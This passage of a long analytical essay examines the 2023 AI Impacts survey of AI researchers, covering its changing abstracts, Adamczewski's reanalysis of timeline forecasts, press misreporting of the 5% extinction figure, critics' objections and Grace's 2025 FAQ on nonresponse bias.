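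The journal version is less clear than the earlier version in one respect. It has no table of variants, and it moves the chart of people giving 10% or more to an appendix. The main text gives the three shares in a parenthesis, labelled "question 1", "question 2" and "question 3", so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn that the highest share is for the question about losing control.

### Individual answers and missing people

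For the date forecasts, the authors drew a random selection of individual forecasts as thin lines behind the averaged curve, much as Grace had done in the 2016 paper. In the journal caption, they explain that the lines convey the range of responses. They also warn that the shaded band around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people answered, and that this does not mean "respondents' predictions converging". This is one of the few places where they name a specific misreading and immediately rule it out.

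The chart of outcomes has one column for each of 800 randomly chosen respondents. In the preprint, the authors say they want it to show that a single axis from optimism to pessimism cannot represent these views. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

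The report also compares respondents with non-respondents, explicitly to look for bias in who took part. The team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Response rates were also below average among researchers with 1,000 or more citations (69% of the overall rate) and among people in Asia (84%). Women expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, and people educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner, but the team otherwise found little connection between these traits and opinions. The comparison can only detect bias related to such traits, and the dispute over non-response continued long afterward.

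The authors themselves do not always distinguish between respondents and AI researchers in general. In an appendix to both versions, they call the similarity of answers across questions and groups "robust evidence" that the majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or similar catastrophe. Harris made the same generalization on stage, but he gave the risk as 10% where they wrote "nontrivial".

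### The abstract in 2024 and 2025

Many people who quote a paper have read only its abstract, so changes there may matter more than a new appendix.

| | Preprint as revised in April 2024 | Journal version, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "the largest survey of its kind" | the date of the survey |
| Bias | nothing | two sentences |
| Milestones by 2028 | AI systems "achieving" them | milestones "being feasible" |
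| Previous survey | "a similar survey", no size given | "our 2022 survey", with its 738 respondents |
| Cause of the good or bad outcomes | "superhuman AI" | high-level machine intelligence |
| 38% to 51% giving at least 10% | stated without qualification | preceded by "Depending on how we asked" |
| Whether faster or slower progress is better | respondents disagreed | nothing |
| Response rate | nothing | nothing |
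| The word "disempowerment" | absent | absent |

"Depending on how we asked" is the most useful addition, because anyone who copies the whole sentence now also copies the warning. The phrase was already in the body of the preprint, and the authors moved it up for the journal version.

The change from "achieving" to "being feasible" deserves more notice, because respondents judged whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system within a year if it chose to, and were told to ignore whether it would. A reader of the preprint's abstract could easily think that the researchers were predicting what AI companies would do by 2028.

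Giving the size of the 2022 sample helps readers judge the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast, because the 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues. However, Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the full 2023 sample.

The new sentences on bias are less satisfactory. They say that the authors took significant steps to minimise and evaluate bias and that "most groups responded at similar rates". That summary is generous, since people in industry, women and highly cited authors were all underrepresented by roughly a third. The abstract also omits the 15% response rate.

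The preprint's abstract ended by saying that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, and that they broadly agreed safety research should get more priority. The journal abstract leaves out the disagreement, which makes it less balanced. In the survey, 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. Someone who reads only that experts want more safety research may well assume that they also want slower progress.

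### The summary in pictures and a question about seniority

AI Impacts published a short blog post of "six interesting bits in pictures" with the preprint. It is more careful than Grace's post of August 2022, which had summed up the danger as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". The new post says that, across four questions, median respondents put the chance of "human extinction or similar" at 5% or more, and a third to a half of participants put it at 10% or more. The words "or similar" include disempowerment, and "participants" limits the result to people who took the survey rather than the whole field.

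The post is just as cautious about dates, and its text gives no year for human-level performance. It says the expected time fell by one to five decades, notes that the questions about HLMI and full automation of labour got very different answers, and directs readers to the thin lines in the charts to see how much individuals disagreed. It again omits how many people AI Impacts had invited. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy complained that the paper gave the response rate so late, when standard practice in their field was to give it up front.

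AI Impacts also keeps a wiki page for the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), last updated on 29 January 2024. Its "Frequently asked questions" section has a single entry, on how seniority affects the results. The entry responds to the objection that if the most experienced people are too busy for surveys, it might be mainly younger people who worry about catastrophe.

The entry acknowledges that authors with over 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, then gives the share of each group that saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

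| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had "little effect". That fits the citation figures, which barely change, better than the figures for years in the field, where the share falls with each step and ends almost ten points below the overall figure. The groups also overlap. People with 20 years in the field are counted in the 5-year and 10-year groups too, which makes experienced and newer researchers look more alike than they are. The page gives no group sizes. The citation counts probably come from the few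 hundred respondents whose details the team looked up, so the figure for 10,000 citations may be based on very few people.

Still, the entry is enough to answer the cruder form of the objection. Even if everyone surveyed had been in the field for 20 years, about half would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The wiki page misreports the answers to a question on whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Its percentages add up to only 80%, and it lists 5% of respondents as answering "very unlikely", where the journal gives 26%. Anyone who quotes the page accurately will make researchers sound much more hopeful than they were.

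### From three answers to one date

The headline dates needed more processing than the percentages did. A commenter on the forum copy of the summary post warned that the gap of more than 60 years between HLMI and full automation of labour "will allow cherry picking". He advised people to quote intervals, never to use just one of the two questions, and to say that expert opinion might be biased. He also wondered why the authors hadn't fitted a three-parameter curve, which could match each person's three answers exactly.

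In December 2024, AI Impacts published a full reanalysis of the 2023 answers along these lines on its website. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) changed four of the original authors' choices and rated his confidence that each change was an improvement.

| Choice | Original report | Adamczewski | Effect, by his rating | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
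| Showing disagreement | random individual curves | a band covering the middle half of respondents | high | very high |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | two separate forecasts | one combined forecast | high | moderate |
| Combining people's curves | mean | median | high | very low |
| Fitting a curve to each person's answers | gamma distribution | a flexible curve through all three points | minimal | high |

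The calculation first fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. The distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can generally match two of the points but not all three. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the original method tends to match two points and miss the third. In one of his examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve puts the chance at 99.98%.

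The reason is the measure of error that the original authors minimised, the squared difference in probability

Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − p̂<sub>i</sub>)²

where p<sub>i</sub> is the respondent's probability at point i and p̂<sub>i</sub> the fitted curve's. By this measure, moving from 90% to 99.98% is no worse than moving from 50% to 60%. In odds it is enormous, from 9 to 1 up to about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski argues for logarithmic loss instead, which penalises such errors heavily, or for a curve that goes through all three points. For the survey as a whole it hardly matters, because the errors largely wash out when hundreds of curves are combined.

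The survey team combined people's forecasts by averaging their probabilities. Averaging their years instead gives a useless result. In the raw answers, the mean number of years to a 50% chance of full automation of labour is about 784,000, while the median is 70. The mean is so high because a few people answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years.

A subtler weakness of the mean of probabilities is that it barely reflects how confident the doubters are. If one person gives 10% and another 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person gives 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the mean only falls to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the result would fall from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use that method directly, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one would determine the result. He chose the median, mainly because it gives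 the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years.

These are the dates that result.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published report has 2116, not 2110, for a 50% chance of full automation of labour.)

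The same answers therefore give a middle date 26 years later than the familiar 2047. The 2047 date itself combines two forecasts. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities produced a forecast of 17 years to HLMI, or 2040, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years produced one of 34 years, or 2057.

The strange date of 2843 comes from averaging. When Adamczewski looked at forecasts of full automation of labour for 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of 50% in such a year matches almost nobody's view. By 2500 most people's curves are close to certainty, but the remaining doubters hold the mean down for centuries more. The median is much less affected by them and climbs much sooner. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether their doubts deserve weight, and Adamczewski's "very low" confidence in the median seems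 right.

Combining the two questions is the more consequential proposal. If HLMI and full automation of labour are the same event, the gap between the forecasts is an effect of wording, and combining them is reasonable. A combined date also stops writers from choosing whichever date suits them. But if respondents understood the questions differently, the combined date of 2073 mixes answers to two questions and is not a forecast for either. In the journal version, published ten months after the reanalysis, Grace and colleagues still report the forecasts separately and use gamma curves and means, though AI Impacts did plan to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys.

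His advice on how to display the results is easier to accept. He would show the median curve with a shaded band for the middle half of respondents, and he would replace the year when the chance reaches 50% with two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the band would run from 1% to 60%, with a quarter of respondents below it and a quarter above. He concedes that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because nobody had answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

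For people who need a one-line summary, he suggests saying that AI experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This range is better than a single year, but it leaves out the disagreement that he considers very important to show, and it calls the respondents "AI experts".

### Accurate quotations that still mislead

A writer with the 2023 report open can produce any of these sentences, and every one is true.

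- More than half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to humans losing control of AI and suffering extinction or similar disempowerment.
- More than six in ten gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance.
- The median respondent put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%.
- The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% in about a year.
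- The average probability of extinction or similar disempowerment hardly changed over the same period.

The last two results are the most awkward pair because they point in different directions. On the question about outcomes in general, respondents seem to have become less worried since 2022, with the mean falling from 14% to 9%. On the general variant of the extinction or disempowerment question, the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. The report gives both results, but its format allows people to quote one without the other.

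The range can also be quoted selectively, since "as many as 51%" and "as few as 38%" are both accurate. The median is even easier to quote alone, and doing so hides the respondents who answered far above it. On the general variant, the median was 5%, but 47% of respondents gave 10% or more.

Each version of the abstract gives 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task (HLMI) and, in the next sentence or two, 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Anyone who reads both sentences will see the conflict, but Adamczewski found that the HLMI numbers had been reported far more widely than those for full automation of labour. Printing the two dates close together had therefore not made people quote both.

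## Press coverage in January 2024 and the authors' interviews

At least five news outlets covered the 2023 survey on 4 January 2024, the day AI Impacts announced the results on social media. Most led with 5%, but they disagreed about what the figure referred to.

Much of the misreading seems to go back to one sentence in New Scientist, which the technology site OODA Loop excerpted. It reported that almost 58% of researchers saw "a 5 per cent chance" of human extinction or another extremely bad outcome. In fact, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of *at least* 5%. About two-thirds of that group, or 38% of all respondents, gave it at least 10%, double the figure New Scientist reported. The sentence was therefore accurate for at most about 20% of respondents, those who answered between 5% and 10%.

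The preprint's abstract does not include the 58% figure, which makes the sentence easy to trace. On 4 January the figure appeared alongside a plain "5%" in Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024), Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* (2024) and FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024). Business Insider and FOX 9 both mentioned New Scientist.

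Mistakes also appeared in other coverage, including The Independent's one-minute video, *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*; Felton's (2024) article for the science site IFLScience, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*; Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*; and a piece on the cryptocurrency and technology site Decrypt. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported the main result correctly.

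| Outlet | What it published | Survey result | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt | only around 5% of researchers see a high chance of extinction | the median probability was 5%; 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10% | far too reassuring |
| Business Insider | almost 58% put the threat at "around 5%" | 58% put it at 5% or more | too reassuring |
| The Independent | 48% of participants saw a 5% chance | 58% of participants gave 5% or more; the 48% were a share of the optimists only | too reassuring |
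| Felton | the mean answer was 5% | the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% | too reassuring |
| Gizmodo | a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | a median of 10% for loss of control leading to extinction or similar disempowerment | number too low, outcome too lethal |
| FOX 9 (headline) | AI brings "at least a 5% chance" of extinction | 42% of respondents gave less than 5% | too alarming |
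| Washington Examiner | a majority saw "a 5% or greater chance" | the same | none |

Decrypt's version is the worst because it mistakes a probability for a share of people, which Grace had warned readers not to do in March 2023. This makes a view held by a third to a half of respondents look like a fringe opinion. Even if "high" meant even odds or more, Decrypt's 5% would be the wrong figure to use, because it is a probability. In the 2022 survey, 9% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

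The errors that made the results sound more alarming were mostly about how much researchers agreed and how severe the outcome would be. FOX 9's headline presented 5% as a minimum that scientists accept, although two in five respondents gave a lower figure. Several headlines also mentioned only AI wiping out humanity, not disempowerment or other very bad outcomes. The same headline could therefore understate how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was and overstate how deadly they expected it to be.

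The authors caused some of the confusion. Felton accurately quoted their phrase "greater than 10 percent", but they should have said "at least 10 percent". AI Impacts made the same mistake in its social media post of 4 January, which DailyAI reprinted, when it said that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". The rest of the post was careful, using the phrases "Median 5% or more" and "human extinction or similar".

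DailyAI led with an incorrect sentence about 58% of researchers and a 5% chance, then printed the post and the correct range from the abstract. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* also opened with the wrong figure, a flat 5% "according to over 1,500" researchers, then pasted in most of the abstract, including the correct range.

The Washington Examiner reported the extinction results correctly but made two other errors. It gave 2047 as the date when machines would beat humans at the survey's 39 sample tasks, but that date is for every possible task. It also said AI would be able to wire a new house within a decade, but respondents expected this to take longer, as FOX 9 correctly reported.

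Two weeks later, Henshall (2024) wrote perhaps the best sentence in the coverage, in a TIME article titled *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*. He wrote that the median respondent thought it 5% likely that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. He also gave the number of people who had answered the questions about dates (1,712) and about specific worries (1,345), so at least one journalist used the question counts that AI Impacts had begun to print. His one mistake was putting the 5% straight after the second count, as though it came from those 1,345 people, when it came from 2,704.

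### Objections to the survey itself

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted four critics, who objected to the survey itself rather than to how reporters had described its results. The magazine stated the main result more accurately than most news stories did. It wrote that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and it put "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in brackets after "extinction".

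Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he said almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion.

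Dietterich is right about the assumption in the extremely bad outcome question. But the medians were just as high or higher on the extinction or disempowerment question, which does not include it, so the assumption can't explain the result. The survey's data give some support to his broader complaint that asking about extinction promotes the idea, since the mean was much higher on the question directly about extinction.

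Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He called the questions "baseless speculation" because they did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. He also thought this vagueness drew attention away from more urgent problems. The question variants that specify a loss of control or a 100-year period partly meet the first objection. But naming a cause seems to raise respondents' estimates, so more specific questions would not necessarily produce lower ones. Van Erven's objection still applies to interpreting the results, because a percentage alone doesn't show what kind of catastrophe the respondent had in mind.

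The article's objection about sponsorship concerned effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which support the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigning on AI, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

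Grace, the only one of the survey's authors quoted in the article, said this criticism was "probably hard to head off". She supposed she could denounce effective altruism, but said she had also written what she considered one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. She added that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". Her reply addresses the authors' opinions but not the charge that the movement's interests had shaped the questions. Scientific American offered no evidence for that charge, and because the questions are public, readers can judge the wording whatever they think of the funders.

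Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the sample because AI Impacts had not included the two main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had ignored hers. She was partly right about who responds, but the citation figures on AI Impacts' wiki page suggest that this hardly affected the answers about catastrophe.

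According to the article, Grace and her colleagues invited more people and added conferences partly because critics had said that earlier surveys had too few respondents to represent the field. This reason does not appear in the preprint, so the article is better evidence that criticism affected the survey's design. The larger sample reduced noise but did not address non-response.

The last objection was that researchers' guesses about the distant future may be a poor guide to the actual risk. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and wanted money to go to research on each risk and benefit instead. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University had told New Scientist that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and the magazine cited a 2012 study in which experts' long-run predictions were no more accurate than the public's.

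Grace defended the survey in Scientific American by saying that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that this deserves "at least one survey". (AI Impacts replied to criticism of its methods at greater length in its 2025 FAQ.) The article's title was harsher than its content. The subheading said only that the survey "may have been biased", and the critics gave reasons to suspect bias but did not show that the numbers were higher than what AI researchers believe.

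### What Grace said when she had an hour

Grace conceded much of the forecasting objection in *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode of 14 March 2024. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. The host asked whether people who gave such different dates in answer to similar questions were really experts in forecasting AI. Grace replied that they were "very unlikely to be experts in forecasting AI", and that she didn't expect them to do well on questions this hard. But she said people have to make decisions that depend on the answers, and she thought the best available method was to ask both people who know about AI and people who know about forecasting.

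She also trusted the long-range forecasts less than the short-range ones, but pointed out that this doesn't show which way they are wrong. The experts' poor forecasting record is therefore no reason for comfort, since they could be underestimating the risk as easily as overestimating it.

The host then asked how the team had made sure that the extinction estimates were informed. "We did not make sure that this is an informed estimate", Grace told the Future of Life Institute. The team had asked some respondents how they had interpreted the questions, but had not yet gone through their explanations.

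Grace had a preliminary result based on respondents' ratings of how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median 9% chance of extinction, against 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace wasn't sure whether this covered one version of the question or several. She also noted that worry may lead people to think about the topic, rather than the other way round. She concluded only that well-informed people don't all find the idea silly. That seems fair, though the ratings are self-reported and don't measure how well people have thought about the subject.

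In an interview, Grace wondered whether respondents meant what they had written, returning to a doubt she had expressed about the 5% figure in 2017. Respondents had ranked false information and the manipulation of public opinion among the scenarios that concerned them most. She asked whether they really considered the destruction of humanity a smaller concern if they believed it had a 5% chance of happening. She suggested that they might have ranked manipulation so high because it makes every other danger harder to govern, but said she did not know if they had reasoned that way. She was also surprised that they were not keener on slowing AI down.

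Grace was much firmer about what the number would mean if people did believe it. The host suggested framing the result positively, since most experts saw no large chance of disaster. She said this might work "for a second", but not on a sensible listener, and compared it to a doctor presenting a cancer diagnosis as good news because the patient will probably live. The comparison is right about the stakes but weaker on the evidence, because a doctor's odds come from earlier patients and there are no earlier cases of human-level AI.

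Grace said that some of her colleagues disagreed with her about why the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were so far apart. She still saw a framing effect, while they thought an occupation might involve more than its tasks. When the team tested the questions on a few people, some misread even explicit wording. They thought that robotics counted only in the question about occupations, or that this question was about machines actually taking the jobs. These tests are small, but they are some of the only direct evidence on why the dates differ so much, and they suggest that at least some respondents were answering different questions.

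Grace described two purposes for the survey, to find out what will happen and what AI researchers think. Poor forecasting undermines only the first. She said that if researchers broadly believe their own work is dangerous, that matters for what kinds of cooperation might be possible, whether or not they are right. This is the stronger case for the survey, and it makes the press errors more serious, because readers can't learn what researchers think from misquoted beliefs.

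A week later Grace appeared on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future with Katja Grace* (Turpentine, 2024). As with the earlier podcast, the title doesn't include a probability. The 90-minute episode covers the survey's methodology and its implications for policymakers, the public and the industry.

### One or two sentences in someone else's article

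The shorter articles differed in how much of Grace's remarks they printed and how they framed them. She told New Scientist that the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than "the exact percentage risk". New Scientist printed this under a headline that gave the exact percentage. Business Insider quoted only the first half of the remark, under a headline that included the words "only a 5% chance". The Washington Examiner quoted the whole remark.

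IT Brew, a newsletter for IT workers, opened with "Phew" and an "average estimate" of 5% for human extinction, then asked Grace whether this was good or bad news. "I think it's totally bad news," she said. Her answer corrected the tone, but the article didn't explain that 5% was the median, that the mean on the same question was more than three times as high, or that the question also covered disempowerment. Grace may have told the reporter all this, but the article included only her verdict and a few general remarks. In one of them she briefly made her case for the survey, saying that researchers are relatively well informed, "even if it's quite hard to guess what will happen", and more responsible for the outcome than most people.

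Henshall had more space, but he mainly cited Grace on why experts disagree about dates. She told him they differ over whether current methods are enough, how far away the goal is if they are, and how much they expect the world to change in general. He also reported her view that governments and companies should prepare now, for instance with mandatory safety testing. Advice like this makes it easier for critics to treat the survey as part of a campaign, though it doesn't bias a questionnaire.

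In September, TIME (2024) published a profile of Grace that correctly reported that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". The profile also stated that researchers all agreed AI safety research needs priority, but the survey found that 70% wanted it to have more priority. It put the year with a 10% chance of HLMI a decade earlier than in the previous survey, whereas Henshall, in the same magazine, had given the two dates as 2027 and 2029, only two years apart.

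Grace told TIME that "maybe without the surveys, people were more wrong about what AI researchers think". She said that anyone who listened only to the loudest five researchers on Twitter would get quite a different picture. Her suggestion is plausible for readers of Semafor or Gizmodo, who at least learned that many researchers take the risk seriously, but less plausible for readers of Decrypt, which reported that hardly any do.

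In the Future of Life Institute episode and in her printed remarks to IT Brew, TIME and Scientific American, Grace did not identify any figure as misquoted. She lists nine articles about the 2023 survey on *Media*, the press page of her website. Five of the headlines give 5% without "at least" or "median", and she lists them without comment. No correction by any of the outlets has turned up.

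## The 2025 FAQ on the survey's methods

Grace published the FAQ, her fullest reply to the survey's critics, on 31 October 2025, according to the AI Impacts blog's post list. No other team that surveys AI researchers seems to have answered its readers at such length. The FAQ has twelve questions and twenty footnotes, and many of the answers begin with "No".

Grace wrote that misunderstandings had "proliferated" and led people to underestimate the method. She wanted to clear them up before the results of the 2024 survey came out, which she expected soon. She considers AI Impacts' method "substantially stronger than is typical" for surveys of AI researchers and attributes most criticism of it to "basic misunderstandings". She doesn't name the critics or outlets she is responding to.

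Her figures come mainly from the 2023 survey, though she adds that the other rounds are "very similar". The questions are similar, but far more people left the 2022 survey before the end, and that was the survey Sundin complained about.

### Skipped questions and dropouts

Grace attributes the small number of answers per question to random assignment and repeats the 2023 report's figure that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered the question on extremely bad outcomes and 95% answered some variant of the question on extinction or disempowerment.

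The question counts in the journal report confirm both figures, so the claim that only a handful of people answered is false for 2023. In 2022, though, the two variants used that year drew 311 answers from 738 people, so Grace's "roughly everyone" is not true of the survey Sundin criticised.

The 97% also needs a qualification that the FAQ omits, because the question about extremely bad outcomes was the only one in the survey that people could not skip. They had to answer it or leave, so the figure shows how many people stayed and is weak evidence of how willing they were to answer. The 95% is better evidence, because people could skip the question about extinction or disempowerment and hardly anyone did.

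Grace then asks whether the people who dropped out could have changed the result. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the final page. To test the worst case, she assumes that the missing 5% were the least worried people in the survey.

Imagine 100 people in order of worry, and let the five least worried leave. The true median lies between the 50th and 51st person. Once five people have gone from the bottom, those two are the 45th and 46th of the 95 who remain, which is about the 47th percentile of the answers the team received. In general, if a share d of the people is missing, all from the bottom, the true median sits at percentile

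p = (0.5 − d) / (1 − d)

of the observed answers. Grace applies this once for people who left early, and a second time in case the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction or disempowerment question. She reports that the answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

Readers can check this against the published results. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so 42.2% gave it less. Because the median answer was 5%, every answer between the 42.2nd and 50th percentiles must also be 5%. The table applies the same formula to larger groups of missing respondents.

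| Who is missing, all of them less worried than the middle person | Share missing | Where the true median sits among the observed answers | Answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% who left early | 5% | 47.4th percentile | 5% |
| The same, plus 5% of the rest who skipped | 9.75% | 44.6th percentile | 5% |
| The most the result can bear | 13.5% | 42.2nd percentile | on the edge |
| Everyone who opened the survey without answering the outcome question | 17.3% | 39.5th percentile | below 5% |

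Grace's bound is sound but slightly too pessimistic, because it subtracts 5% twice. Only 5.1% of respondents answered no variant of the extinction or disempowerment question, and that figure already includes those who left early.

The last row supports her argument less well. Her bound covers only people who answered at least one question, but another 492 opened the survey and answered nothing. She discusses them separately, noting that they could see only three pages before the software required an answer, and that only the third page mentions extinction. Most had probably left before reaching it, and there is no reason to think they would all have given less than 5%. Still, her remark that there is "barely any room for bias" from dropouts is true only of people who had started answering.

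The bound is weaker for the 2022 result. So many people's answers were missing that year that the true median probability of an extremely bad outcome could have been as low as the 34th percentile of the answers given, and a quarter of those answers were zero.

Another theory is that people quit in disapproval when they saw how much of the survey was about extinction. Grace replies that half the respondents first got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, and that the extinction or disempowerment question comes at the end. A better answer is that few people quit at any point.

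### The people who never took part

Roughly 85% of invited researchers did not respond, which is too many for worst-case bounds to be useful. When more than half of a group is missing, their answers could determine the median regardless of what everyone else answered. About 1,563 respondents, or 8.5% of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share among everyone reached would be 8.5% if all those who left no answer would have given less than 5%, and 94% if they all would have given 5% or more.

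Grace therefore has to argue that the researchers who did not respond resemble those who did, and her answer here is "Probably not" instead of "No". How closely they must resemble each other depends on the conclusion being drawn. The next table starts from the 57.8% of respondents who gave at least 5% and shows what the share would be among all the researchers, including those who did not respond, if people who would give at least 5% were more willing to take part than the rest.

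| How much likelier the more worried researchers were to take part | Share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% |
|---|---|
| equally likely | 58% |
| 1.37 times | 50% |
| 2 times | 41% |
| 3 times | 31% |
| 5.5 times | 20% |

A modest difference in response rates, such as about 17% among the more worried researchers and 13% among the others, would be enough to bring the median below 5%. Gaps of that size occurred in 2023, when people with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. Only a far larger gap would make this level of concern a fringe view. Grace argues mainly against "massive bias", and the numbers support her on that. Her headline median of 5% is more sensitive to bias, although a modest bias would probably still leave it at a few percent.

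She offers several pieces of evidence that the bias is small, and they vary widely in strength. One is the vague invitation, which in 2023 gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". The opening page of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire was similarly vague, describing a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". This is fairly good evidence that people who didn't already know the survey could not decide whether to take part based on their views on risk.

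Some people did know what the survey was about. The emails named some of the team, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. Grace says that the linked pages do not feature extinction prominently and that the 2022 wiki page is not "a particularly compelling read". But by October 2023 Harris and Tegmark had quoted the survey to large audiences, so researchers could have known its subject without following a link. In the journal report, Grace and colleagues concede that familiarity was "increasingly likely", because past surveys had drawn so much attention and many researchers had already taken one. Grace does not repeat this in the FAQ, where she doubts that very many people recognised the team.

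She makes a good comparison with 2016, when AI Impacts was, in her words, "extremely non-famous". The response rate was higher that year than in 2023, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%, so fame can hardly explain that result. She also mentions that only four people brought up her name in their comments on the 2024 survey, but this is poor evidence, since anyone who recognised her and deleted the email left no comment.

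Grace also treats the low dropout rate as a clue about people who never started the survey. She reasons that if researchers were avoiding it because they disliked questions about extinction, more of those who did start would have quit when they reached one. This inference is sensible but weak, because people who had already answered several questions and would get $50 for finishing had a reason to continue that people who deleted the invitation email did not have.

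She accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received invitations. As an upper estimate of their number, she counts everyone who reported giving "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% of respondents. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have done so, so the group is too small to produce the result.

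For her best evidence, she goes further and excludes everyone who had given the subject even a moderate amount of thought. That leaves people who had thought about it "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they feel strongly about it, so it looks very unlikely that worried enthusiasts produced the 5% median.

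The test can remove enthusiasts from the sample, but it can't account for sceptics who declined the survey. A researcher who has thought about AI risk, finds it silly and ignores surveys on it is missing from both the whole sample and the subset who had thought little about it.

A table in the journal report contains an error that makes it seem to undermine this evidence. In the table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Critics could take this as proof that pessimists with a strong interest in the subject dominate the sample. But the next table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Two figures in one column (71% and 41%) were probably swapped, and "greater than 10%" should probably read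 "at least 10%", a mistake that also appears elsewhere in the report. With 41% instead of 71%, the combined figure for the two groups is 38%, which matches the figure for the whole sample.

Some researchers do decline because of their opinions, as Dietterich told Scientific American he had done. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Out of tens of thousands, 12 did. Among other reasons, two of them said they wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have: support for slowing AI down and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

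From this poll of 12 volunteers, Grace gets a figure of "something like 10%" of non-respondents, which she thinks is probably too high and would have little effect anyway. The effect would indeed be small at 10%. If that tenth would all have given less than 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone would still give at least 5%. But two out of 12 is 17%, and at that rate the share would fall to just under half. A poll this small can't distinguish 10% from 17%, or from much higher and lower figures, so it provides almost no evidence for either side.

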